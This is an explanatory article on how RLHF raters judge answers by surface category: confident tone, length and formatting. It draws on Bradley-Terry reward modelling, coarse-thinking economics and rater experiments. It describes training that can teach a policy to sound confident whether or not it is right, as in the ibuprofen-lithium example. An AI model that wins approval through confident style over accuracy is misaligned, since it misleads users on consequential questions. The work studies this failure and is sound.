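# How raters' judgement by surface category affects reward-model training

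## From human ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers pay raters to compare answers, fit a second model to the results so that it can score new answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. The method suits qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. Correctness is harder, because a rater may respond to how confident, expert or thorough an answer looks rather than to whether it is right, and training then passes that preference on to the model.

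A user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder. One answer says yes in three tidy paragraphs, reasoning that the drugs don't interact because the liver breaks down ibuprofen while the kidneys remove lithium. The other answer, in two heavily hedged sentences, says there may be a problem because ibuprofen can slow the kidneys' removal of lithium and raise its level in the blood, so it might be best to ask a pharmacist. The hedged answer is right, and the confident one is dangerously wrong even though both of its facts about the liver and kidneys are true. A rater with a few minutes, no training in pharmacology and nowhere to look things up still has to choose between them.

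### Collecting the comparisons

After pretraining on huge amounts of text, a language model only continues the text it is given. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, training the model on example questions and answers until it answers questions instead of continuing them. Then they have the model generate two answers to a prompt, show both to a rater and record which one the rater prefers. These records are the preference data.

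The recorded data contain much less information than the rater's judgement. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes the usual interfaces, which offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used eight steps, but the developers reduced these to a single bit, A or B, before training the reward model. A rater who slightly preferred the confident ibuprofen answer and a rater who was sure of it therefore produce the same record. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also lists this weakness of pairwise comparisons. The rater's reasons are usually lost too. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong.

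It is also somewhat unclear what a rater's choice is meant to show. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that developers give raters, mostly without saying which they intend. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. Giving evidence about a fact typically requires credentials, such as expertise or first-hand knowledge, and the ibuprofen rater has none. If the rater was only asked which answer they prefer, then on Coyne's account they need not be giving evidence of anything. But the reward model's training data look the same whichever role the rater had in mind.

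### From choices to scores

The reward model is itself a language model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one, adapted to put out a single number for each answer. To fit that number to raters' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred:

P(y1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r1 − r2)))

Here y1 and y2 are the two answers, r1 and r2 are their rewards, and β is the rationality parameter, which measures how consistently a rater picks the answer with the higher reward. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 1, the probability that the rater picks the higher-reward answer is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of 2 raises it to 88%, and equal rewards give each answer 50%. Raising β to 3 with a gap of 1 gives 95%. At β = 0 the rater picks each answer half the time, whatever the rewards.

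Only the gap between the two answers' scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Because β and the gap matter only through their product, raters' choices alone cannot distinguish careful raters comparing similar answers from careless raters comparing very different ones. Many papers avoid this problem by leaving β out, which is the same as setting it to 1.

Training uses the formula in reverse: developers start with the raters' choices and look for rewards that would have made those choices likely. For each pair, the reward model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. Over many thousands of pairs, these penalties push the model towards rewarding whatever features of a text go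 along with being chosen. The model has to rely on such general features because it will later score answers that no rater has read.

### What the formula assumes

This procedure assumes, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) spell out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, that for any pair of answers there is a stable probability that one is preferred to the other, and that disagreement among raters is noise around it. If noise is the only problem, more ratings will average it out. Suppose the hesitant ibuprofen answer really is one point better and β is 1. About 73% of raters would then choose it, and the other 27% would choose the worse answer because they were tired, rushed or careless with the mouse. A hundred independent ratings would estimate the 73% with a standard error of about four percentage points, and ten thousand would reduce that error to under half a percentage point.

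The formula cannot represent a rater who tends to prefer the worse answer. A low β describes less consistent raters, but whenever β is above zero, the better answer still wins more than half the time. So if 70 of 100 raters choose the confident, wrong answer, the fit can only account for their choices by scoring that answer higher, by ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points. Collecting more ratings of the same sort makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

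Mixed groups of raters cause the same kind of trouble. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat the preference that reaches the reward model as an average over the different states raters may be in. Their paper proposes a hypothesis about stress and distress and a plan for testing it, so it is not evidence that such shifts occur, but the averaging applies much more widely. Suppose, with made-up figures, that rested raters choose the right answer 73% of the time and hurried ones 40%. If each group provides half the ratings, the right answer wins 56.5% of comparisons, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 point to about 0.26. If hurried raters provide three quarters of the ratings, the right answer wins only about 48%, and the wrong answer scores higher. This can happen even if the raters don't influence one another, as long as their errors point in the same direction.

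### Surface features, surface categories and accuracy

The look of an answer could make many raters err in the same direction. A surface feature is anything a reader can see without checking the content, such as length, tone or formatting. A surface category is a familiar kind of text to which a rater assigns an answer based on those features. Accuracy is whether the answer's claims are true. The confident ibuprofen answer has three paragraphs, a causal explanation and no hedges (features), so it looks like an expert explanation (category), but it is wrong (accuracy). The hesitant answer is right, but it looks like a guess because it is short and hedged.

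It is reasonable for raters to pay attention to categories. Suppose that 90% of the confident, well-organised explanations a rater has read in leaflets and textbooks were right, against 60% of the hesitant ones. A rater in a hurry would then usually be right to trust the confident text. Such texts tend to be reliable because pharmacists and editors check them, and people who don't know the subject mostly don't get to write them.

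A language model can write in the same manner without any of that checking. Both answers in a comparison often come from the same model, so an expert tone in one doesn't show that a more knowledgeable author wrote it. If the model's confident and hesitant answers are each right 70% of the time, an answer's manner carries no information about its accuracy, and a rater who still relies on it gains nothing. Manner may carry some information, since a model might hedge more on questions it tends to get wrong, but the rater has no way of knowing how strong that link is. Relying on manner in this way is an example of what economists call coarse thinking, which means grouping different situations into one category and drawing the same inferences in all of them.

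Surface features also matter in their own right, which makes the problem hard to isolate. RLHF Book, the textbook that includes Lambert's chapter, describes this stage of training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. In one of its examples, a user panicking about a presentation gets either a blunt reply or a warm one. A rater can reasonably prefer the warm reply, because warmth is part of what the user needed. The problem arises when raters judge by style instead of accuracy on a question where accuracy is what counts, and a choice of A over B does not show whether they did so. Lambert treats raters' biases towards length, certain formatting and flattery as well known, and adds that the length and formatting biases are easier to detect and reduce in training than the bias towards flattery.

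### Training the policy

Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, the language model they want to improve. The policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters don't look at these answers during the process.

Since the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, developers usually add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point. For each answer, training subtracts from the reward κ times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become than it was under the starting model, where κ is the KL weight; the average of that logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that gives the penalty its name. With κ = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points.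 (Many papers write this weight as β, although it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.)

Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without changing the policy. It draws N answers to a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The larger N is, the more strongly the selection favours whatever the reward model rewards. Rejection sampling filters candidate answers in a similar way, then trains the policy on the ones it keeps. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a book chapter, calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field.

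Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference data, so a bias in the ratings can still reach the policy. Developers keep buying new ratings during training because ratings work best when the answers come from a recent version of the model. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, as six weeks of weekly batches, and says Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

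### Where human comparisons remain in 2026

Developers now have sources of reward other than human ratings, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses two of them alongside RLHF. With verifiable rewards, used mostly in mathematics and coding, a program checks the answer, for example against a known solution. With rubric rewards, an AI judge marks an answer against a list of explicit criteria and combines the marks into one score. AI judges can also replace raters in choosing between two answers. This is cheap at scale but, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, may introduce the judge's own biases. A program that compares a final number with an answer key can do little to assess a page of medical advice, so human judgement remains most useful on open-ended questions. Many of those are also hard for raters to check.

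Some of the alternatives also depend on human comparisons. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses pairwise preference data to train both the model that writes the rubrics and the judge that applies them, and rewards them for recovering the human ordering. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September, collects no new ratings and takes its rewards from an existing open reward model. Its developers excluded instruction-following prompts from this stage because that reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer met complex constraints.

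The leading laboratories still pay for human ratings. Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that roughly 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations as well as rate fixed answers, so the number of comparisons is unknown.

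In his course slides, Lambert writes that synthetic example answers have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning. For preference data, he notes that academic work finds AI judgements perform about as well as human ones, but frontier laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage and guard it. The exact mix of human and synthetic data behind the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

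## A model of people who judge by category

*Coarse Thinking and Persuasion* (Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2008) uses a mathematical model of coarse thinking to explain why advertisements with no useful information still sell things. One of its examples is a shampoo that Alberto Culver sold with the slogan "We put silk in the bottle". The shampoo did contain some silk, but a company spokesman conceded during the campaign that silk "doesn't really do anything for hair".

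Mullainathan and colleagues suggest that buyers know they are choosing a shampoo, but interpret "silk" as they would if they were judging hair, where silkiness is a good sign. A rater who knows that a language model wrote an answer, and still trusts its expert tone, may be making the same mistake. Economists usually assume instead that persuasion works by giving people information. On that assumption, the silk should be worthless, unless buyers were unsure whether it improves a shampoo.

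### Three situations and two categories

In the model, a person judges the quality of something in a situation they can identify, called situation 0. Two other situations resemble it. If situation 0 is choosing an investment fund, situation 1 might be hiring a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, and situation 2 might be seizing a chance to get rich. The person first learns a public fact that no one can alter, such as whether the stock market rose last year, and then receives a message. In situation 0 a persuader chooses the message, while in the other two it is always truthful.

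A fully rational person would consider only what this evidence means in situation 0. A coarse thinker has no separate idea of situation 0, so they group it with situation 1 or with situation 2, but never with both. They pick whichever category is more likely given the evidence. Since situation 0 belongs to both categories, the choice depends on which of the other two situations has the larger product of how common it is and how often it produces evidence like this.

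The car rental firm Avis, which was smaller than Hertz, advertised for about forty years with the slogan "We are number two. We try harder." Customers could see a second-placed firm as a loser or an underdog. Suppose, with made-up figures, that losers account for 40% of the situations a customer has in mind and underdogs for 20%, and that 60% of underdogs visibly try harder but only 20% of losers do. Without the slogan, the customer thinks of Avis as a loser. With it, the customer weights each category's share by the proportion who try harder, which gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for underdogs and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for losers. The customer now thinks of Avis as an underdog and ignores the loser category completely, even though the odds in favour of the underdog are only three to two.

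Once the coarse thinker has chosen a category, they average over the two situations in it:

Expected quality = (1 − w) × (quality the evidence implies in situation 0) + w × (quality it implies in the familiar situation)

The category weight, w, is the share of the judgement that rests on the category. In the 2008 model it equals the familiar situation's share of the category, so if a person meets the familiar situation four times as often as situation 0, w is 0.8. As w falls towards zero, the coarse thinker's judgement approaches the rational one. Mullainathan and colleagues also analyse a version in which the weights change with the evidence, and their main results still hold with minor changes.

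### How the average distorts evidence

Averaging makes people underreact to useful evidence. Suppose w is 0.4, an ordinary shampoo deserves 5 out of 10, and one that doesn't sting the eyes deserves 8. Stinging doesn't affect how good someone's hair is, so the hair part of the average stays the same. The coarse thinker's rating rises by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points when it should rise by 3.

The same average makes people react to useless evidence, which Mullainathan and colleagues call transference. Suppose a shampoo deserves 5 with or without silk, but silky hair deserves 8 and dull hair deserves 4. Without silk, the coarse thinker rates the shampoo at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6. With silk, the rating is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2, which is 1.6 points higher even though the shampoo is no better.

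Framing changes which category people use. Customers already knew that Avis was second to Hertz. Suppose that coming second implies a quality of 3 for a loser and 7 for an underdog, that Avis really deserves 5, and that w is 0.5. A customer who thinks of Avis as a loser rates it at 4, and one who thinks of it as an underdog rates it at 6. The slogan can raise the rating from 4 to 6 even if trying harder is unrelated to quality within either category, because it changes how the customer interprets a fact they already knew. Mullainathan and colleagues take this broad sense of framing from the sociologist Erving Goffman, whereas framing in economics more commonly concerns whether people see an outcome as a gain or a loss.

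*A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2025) gives categories a somewhat different role. They determine which features a person pays attention to. Fancy packaging makes a jar of jam seem like a treat, so the shopper thinks about taste and neglects the price. On this account, Avis's slogan drew attention to effort and away from Hertz's success. The difference could matter for raters, because the 2008 formula represents two different mistakes as a high w. A rater might notice an error in an expert-sounding answer and give the error too little weight, or might never look for errors because the answer seemed like a kind that doesn't need checking.

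### When an empty message pays

Mullainathan and colleagues then ask when a persuader would pay to change a message that contains no information about quality. In their Proposition 1, the audience is rational and doesn't react to the message, so the persuader can do no better than pass on the original signal. If changing the signal costs anything, passing it on unchanged is the only best strategy.

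Proposition 2 covers coarse thinkers whose category the message can't change. If the cost of replacing the less favourable message with the more favourable one is below a threshold c*, the persuader always replaces it. The threshold is:

c* = w × (quality the favourable message implies in the familiar situation − quality the unfavourable one implies there)

For the shampoo, the threshold c* is 0.4 × (8 − 4) = 1.6 points, the amount the silk added to the buyer's rating. The threshold rises with w and with how much the cue matters in the familiar situation. Situation 0 adds nothing to it because the cue is useless there.

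In this version of the model, an audience can't protect itself by working out the persuader's strategy. Mullainathan and colleagues prove that coarse thinkers who know the strategy hold the same beliefs about quality as coarse thinkers who take every message at face value. Both groups' reaction comes from the familiar situation, where nobody is faking anything, so knowing about the faking in situation 0 doesn't help. If raters think like this, telling them that models can sound confident for no good reason would achieve nothing unless it also changed the category or lowered w.

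The threshold also fits an old distinction in marketing between high-involvement and low-involvement products. Mullainathan and colleagues suggest that a high-involvement product takes up most of its own category in the buyer's mind, which makes w small and leaves little room for empty advertising. In their account, people often don't bother to think carefully, even if they could, perhaps because it isn't worth their while. Rating looks more like the low-involvement case, since a rater who picks the wrong answer about ibuprofen and lithium won't be taking the drugs.

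When a message can change the category, Proposition 3 gives a similar threshold and implies that a persuader may hold back good news if it would put people in an unhelpful frame of mind. To look for this behaviour, Mullainathan and colleagues collected 1,469 financial advertisements from *Business Week* and 4,971 from *Money*, covering roughly 1994 to 2003. The share of stock-fund advertisements that mentioned the fund's own past returns rose and fell with the market, with a correlation above 0.7 in both magazines.

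The number of T. Rowe Price's large stock funds that were beating the market rose sharply in 2001 and 2002, yet the company, the most frequent advertiser in the sample, cut its advertisements that reported returns to nearly zero. This counts against the simpler explanation that funds advertise their returns when the returns are good. The 2008 explanation is that any mention of returns makes readers think of grabbing an opportunity, which has little appeal when prices are falling. The advertising pattern is suggestive, but it comes from one company and doesn't show what readers believed.

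### Evidence from temperatures, jackets and earnings

The model assumes that people treat members of a category as more alike than they are. *Memory-Based Judgments About Multiple Categories* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) supports this assumption. In the study, 177 students at Brown University estimated the average high and low temperatures in Providence, Rhode Island, on 48 dates, four in each month. They underestimated the difference between dates in the same month and overestimated the difference between dates in neighbouring months, as if the change of month itself affected the weather.

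After a second experiment, Krueger and Clement attributed the entire effect to people shrinking the differences within a month. This is good evidence for the underreaction part of the model. It suggests that a right answer and a wrong answer in the same confident style would seem more alike than they are. The result is weaker evidence for transference, because the students didn't take a cue from one situation and apply it in another.

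The study of jackets comes closer. In 1994 Carpenter, Glazer and Nakamoto had people rate hypothetical products from lists of attributes. Mullainathan and colleagues report that participants preferred down jackets with "alpine class" filling even after being told that this attribute was irrelevant. They suggest that participants may have carried the association over from skis, where alpine qualities matter. Another interpretation is that participants assumed no manufacturer would mention a filling that added nothing, though this is somewhat harder to believe because they had been told it was irrelevant.

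Neither study shows when people rely more on categories. *Coarse Categories in a Complex World* (Graeber, Roth and Sammon, 2025) addresses this question using company earnings. A news story might give a precise number, such as earnings of $1.80 per share, and a category, such as whether the company beat analysts' forecasts. Investors can tell good news from bad quite easily, but it is hard to work out how much an extra five cents should change the share price.

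Their model is also a weighted average. A person forms a first impression from the category and combines it with a noisy estimate based on the number. The noisier that estimate is, the more weight the first impression gets. A harder decision should therefore make people react more strongly to whether a company beat its forecast, and less strongly to by how much it beat or missed it.

Graeber and colleagues found this pattern in the stock market's response to more than 176,000 earnings announcements between 1986 and 2019. When a company was one standard deviation harder to value than average, its share price was about 13% more sensitive to earnings surprises very close to the forecast, where most of the effect comes from whether earnings beat or missed the forecast. Over a much wider range of surprises, its share price was about 13% less sensitive. Companies also differ in many other ways,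 so the researchers ran an experiment as well.

In the experiment, investors read news stories about five real companies and predicted how each share price would move that day. Half got a harder version of the task, with extra, irrelevant background text and a 40-second limit to stay eligible for a bonus. Among the 897 investors in the final sample, those with the harder task were 50% more sensitive to surprises near the forecast and 20% less sensitive over the full range. The experiment changed the text and the time limit together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

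Raters often judge long answers on unfamiliar subjects in little time, so w plausibly rises when an answer is hard to check. But the two tasks differ. A news story states outright whether a company beat its forecast, and that information is true and relevant. A rater has to infer a category from an answer's style, and the category may be unrelated to accuracy. Graeber and colleagues also found that the market reacted less to surprises, especially small ones, when analysts' forecasts varied widely, which made it less clear what counted as a beat. By the same logic, style should raise an answer's rating less when the answer doesn't clearly belong to a familiar kind of text.

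The two models also differ over what determines w. In the 2008 model, w depends on how common the familiar situation is compared with the present one. A rater who has read thousands of model answers should have a lower w than a beginner, because model answers make up more of the category in their mind. In Graeber and colleagues' model, w depends on difficulty, so an experienced rater could still rely heavily on style when the question is outside their field.

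### The model applied to a rater

To apply the 2008 model to a rater, let situation 0 be judging an answer from a language model and let the familiar situation be listening to a human expert. Then:

Value = (1 − w) × (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong) + w × (how often answers of that form are right in the familiar situation)

Suppose that confident human experts are right 80% of the time and hesitant ones 50%. These figures are made up too. A hesitant, correct answer is worth (1 − w) + 0.5w, or 1 − 0.5w. A confident, wrong answer gets nothing for its content and 0.8w for its form. The four possible kinds of answer then have these values:

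| Answer | Formula | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 − 0.2w | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Hesitant and right | 1 − 0.5w | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.8w | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Hesitant and wrong | 0.5w | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

At w = 0.5, the rater undervalues the hesitant, correct answer about ibuprofen but still scores it above the confident, wrong one, 0.75 to 0.40. At w = 0.8, the rater prefers the wrong answer, 0.64 to 0.60. The wrong answer scores 0.8w and the correct one scores 1 − 0.5w, so the rater prefers the wrong answer when w is above 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

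Making a hesitant answer confident without changing its claims gains 0.3w, whether the answer is right or wrong. This gain is the threshold c* from Proposition 2, since 0.3 is the difference between 80% and 50%. Making a wrong answer right without changing its form gains 1 − w. At w = 0.5, confidence adds 0.15 and correctness adds 0.50. At w = 0.8, confidence adds 0.24 and correctness only 0.20, which is why the confident, wrong answer wins. The bias matters even if a rater doesn't prefer wrong answers, because a confident tone gains something at any w above zero.

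The switching point depends on how strongly the rater associates confidence with accuracy. If confident experts were right only ten percentage points more often than hesitant ones, w would have to exceed about 0.91 before the rater preferred a confident, wrong answer. Even if confident experts were always right and hesitant ones always wrong, w would have to exceed 0.5.

These thresholds are too high for many raters, because the formula assumes that any attention a rater gives to the content shows them which answer is correct. A rater with no training in pharmacology can't judge the content that reliably. Suppose that after reading both answers closely, they think the right one has a 65% chance of being correct and the wrong one 35%. Correctness is then worth only 0.3 × (1 − w), and the confident, wrong answer wins once w passes 0.5. If they learn nothing from the content, the wrong answer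 wins at any w above zero. The 0.77 threshold applies to a rater who can recognise a right answer when they read it.

### Where the analogy strains

The rater formula is an analogy, not an established finding. No published study seems to have applied the 2008 model to people who rate AI answers. Researchers have tested it in finance. *Does Coarse Thinking Matter for Option Pricing?*, for example, describes an experiment on whether people price a financial option by analogy with the stock it is based on. Shoppers and investors also usually judge one product at a time, while a rater sees two answers side by side and may more easily notice that they contradict each other.

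The nearest work on raters is probably *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with bias through β, the rationality parameter. Some earlier methods fitted a single β to account for systematic bias across types of feedback. This paper treats bias as dependent on the context and the particular response, so that training needn't discount the judgements of raters who aren't biased in situations where bias is likely. But no positive β can describe a rater who consistently values the wrong answer more highly, as the rater at w = 0.8 does.

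The persuader has no exact counterpart either. Alberto Culver put silk in its shampoo to sell it, but a policy has no such intention. During preference data collection, it may produce one answer that happens to sound more confident than the other. If raters choose that answer for its tone, training can make the tone more common without anyone intending it. Selection can therefore have some of the same effect as a persuader, although the cost in Proposition 2 becomes harder to interpret. The nearest equivalent is the KL penalty, but this is small for a model that already writes confidently much of the time.

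A more serious problem is that the 2008 propositions assume the message carries no information about quality in situation 0. This is true of silk in shampoo, but a model's tone may carry some. Suppose the model's confident answers are right 70% of the time and its hesitant ones 60%. A rater who can't check the content should then favour the confident answer by ten percentage points. A rater who judges entirely by what they know of human experts favours it by thirty points, of which only twenty are a mistake.

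*Categorization and Coordination* argues that when people have few past experiences to draw on, sorting those experiences into broad categories may be the best way to predict something new. A rater who has seen a few dozen answers from a particular model can hardly know how often its confident answers are right, and might do worse by estimating this from so few cases than by relying on a lifetime of listening to people. The argument for using the category is weaker when the rater can check the claims, because a confident tone is no evidence that an answer is right once the rater has found it to be wrong.

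Measuring w is also difficult. If an experimenter rewrites a hesitant answer in a confident tone and its rating goes up by 0.15, the increase is consistent with w = 0.5 and the thirty-point gap between confident and hesitant experts, but also with w = 0.75 and a twenty-point gap. To distinguish these, the experimenter would also have to change whether the answer is correct while keeping its tone the same, or find out how accurate the rater expects confident and hesitant answers to be.

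## What raters infer about accuracy from tone, length and formatting

A rater who picks the longer of two answers may think it is more accurate, or may like the extra detail. Only the belief about accuracy could be transference, the coarse thinker's habit of carrying over a cue from a situation where it is informative. To separate the two, an experimenter has to ask raters about accuracy rather than preference and independently check which answers are accurate. The two studies that come closest to this date from 2023 and used models that are now several generations old. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 add some evidence, including some that contradicts the earlier findings, but most are small or test something else.

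### Errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, suspected that a single overall score hides how raters arrive at it. They collected 900 responses from four models and the datasets' reference texts, for prompts that asked for news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group of raters scored each response from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. A separate group checked each response for ten types of error, such as getting a fact wrong, refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself or misrepresenting the prompt. Because the groups didn't overlap, the list of errors couldn't influence the overall scores.

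The researchers then used a Lasso regression, which drops predictors that contribute little, to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. The regression dropped four types of error, but these were also the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of answers, so there was little data for estimating their effects.

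A low weight for factual errors might mean that raters don't mind them or that they don't notice them. The raters who marked errors agreed with one another much less about facts (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Noisy marks make an error look less important in a regression than it is, so some of the difference in weights may come from the marking rather than from what raters value. These raters were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median earnings were a little over £13 an hour. That works out at under three minutes to read two answers, look up their claims and go through the list of errors.

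To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these mismatched answers lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although a mismatch doesn't make an answer less accurate and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence their judgement of each error, which would mean that marks for factual errors partly reflect whether the rater liked the answer.

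In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions to respond cautiously and uncertainly, or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or in simple words as if to a child, or in technical language as if they were experts. Raters saw the 1,500 resulting answers but not the instructions. Separate groups again gave overall scores and marked errors, and a third group rated how assertive and how complex each answer was, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. Because the change in style could also affect how often the models were wrong, Hosking and colleagues marked about 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers that each group marked as having an error, excluding answers that refused the request.

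| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: authors | Repetition: raters | Repetition: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 1.2 | 10.5 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 3.2 | 15.2 |

Raters marked the fewest factual errors in the authoritative answers and the most in the cautious ones. The authors found nearly the most errors in the authoritative answers and the fewest in the cautious ones. Raters marked errors at more than half the authors' rate in the cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in the authoritative ones.

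This is good evidence that tone affects raters' beliefs about accuracy, since the question was about facts and the experimenters controlled the tone. The mismatched answers suggest that raters may instead have liked the authoritative answers more and so marked fewer errors of every kind. The results for complex language count somewhat against this explanation. Complex language also raised overall scores slightly, but raters marked about as many factual errors in complex answers as in ordinary ones (4.4% and 4.3%). If liking an answer were enough to make its facts seem right, raters should have marked fewer factual errors in the complex answers.

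The same comparison does not fit well with a simple version of the category account. Long words and technical terms should make an answer look like an expert explanation at least as much as a confident tone does. Yet raters seem to have treated confidence, but not vocabulary, as a sign of accuracy, even though the complex answers were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones. Perhaps "expert explanation" is too broad a name for the category that raters use.

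Raters marked repetition in 1.2% of the authoritative answers, while the authors marked it in 10.5%. Raters can spot repetition without knowing the subject, so ignorance can't fully explain why they missed it. The gap fits Bordalo and colleagues' idea that a category directs attention, because raters may read a confident answer less carefully. It is equally consistent with raters having formed a good first impression of the answer.

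The authors knew what the experiment was testing when they marked the errors, and they acknowledge that their marks aren't strictly unbiased. Dividing 300 answers among five versions also leaves at most about 60 for each, so the 12.5% for cautious answers is about six answers and the 24.6% for authoritative ones is about 14. Those numbers are too small to be confident that the authoritative answers were less accurate. The safer conclusion is that raters missed most of the errors and missed a larger share when the tone was authoritative.

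The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so they differed in more than tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which is why the comparison leaves refusals out. The models, which included Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, got facts wrong in about a fifth of their ordinary answers by the authors' count. Raters may behave differently with more accurate models, although it isn't obvious whether they would check more or less.

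Across all the answers, overall quality scores correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68) and perceived complexity (0.53). These correlations don't show that raters inferred accuracy from either. Raters might simply like assertive answers, or good answers might seem more assertive to them.

An appendix reports that the raters who marked errors also gave each answer an overall score, and that these scores were more closely related to almost every type of error than the scores from raters who hadn't seen the list. Asking about errors had primed them to take errors into account, though this doesn't show that the list helped them find more errors. Raters who produce ordinary preference data are only asked which answer is better, so their choices may reflect errors even less than the marks in this study do.

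### Long wrong answers and short right ones

Hosking and colleagues had to estimate which answers contained errors, but *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) used answers with planted errors. Wu and Aji chose 40 questions that needed no specialist knowledge, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write six versions of each answer. One was correct, three had minor or major factual errors, and two were factually correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each version had a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50, and they edited answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a mixture of yoga and flute-playing.

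On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd raters compared the answers in pairs and could declare a tie. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Another 20 raters, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs under the same instructions. They had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but weren't specialists in the questions' subjects.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. All versions started at 1,000. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. One point of reward equals about 174 Elo points when β is 1.

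| Version | Crowd raters | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

Crowd raters put the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons. A reward model that fitted these ratings exactly would score the long answers about 0.32 higher. Experts put the short correct answers ahead by 137 points, equivalent to winning about 69% of comparisons.

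The crowd raters preferred correct answers to wrong ones of the same length, but they gave accuracy less weight than length. Lengthening a correct answer gained 121 points with them, while removing the major errors from a long answer gained only 66. With experts, the same changes gained 133 and 270 points. The two groups valued length about equally and differed mainly in how much they valued, or noticed, accuracy.

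Wu and Aji varied length and correctness separately, so their results can be used to estimate w, the category weight. With the same made-up thirty-point difference as before, form gains 0.3w and correctness gains 1 − w. For the crowd, the ratio of the form gain to the correctness gain is 121 to 66, or about 1.8, which gives a w of about 0.86. For the experts, the ratio is about 0.5, which gives a w of about 0.62. Only the crowd's w is above 0.77, the threshold for preferring a wrong answer.

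These estimates are illustrative, not measured. Like the threshold, they depend on the assumption that raters can recognise a wrong answer. They also depend on the assumption that raters like length only because they think it signals accuracy. Relaxing either assumption would lower both estimates. Raters may also have preferred longer answers partly because they were following instructions, since Wu and Aji say the criteria for judging included the level of detail.

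Raters also judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which comes closer to testing whether their impressions of an answer's style carry over to their judgements of its accuracy. Crowd raters scored long correct answers 93 points higher for accuracy than short correct ones (1056 against 963), although the long answers were only about 50 words longer and neither kind contained factual errors. Experts also rated the long answers higher (1180 against 1040). Among the short answers, crowd raters scored correct ones only eight points higher for accuracy than those with several major errors.

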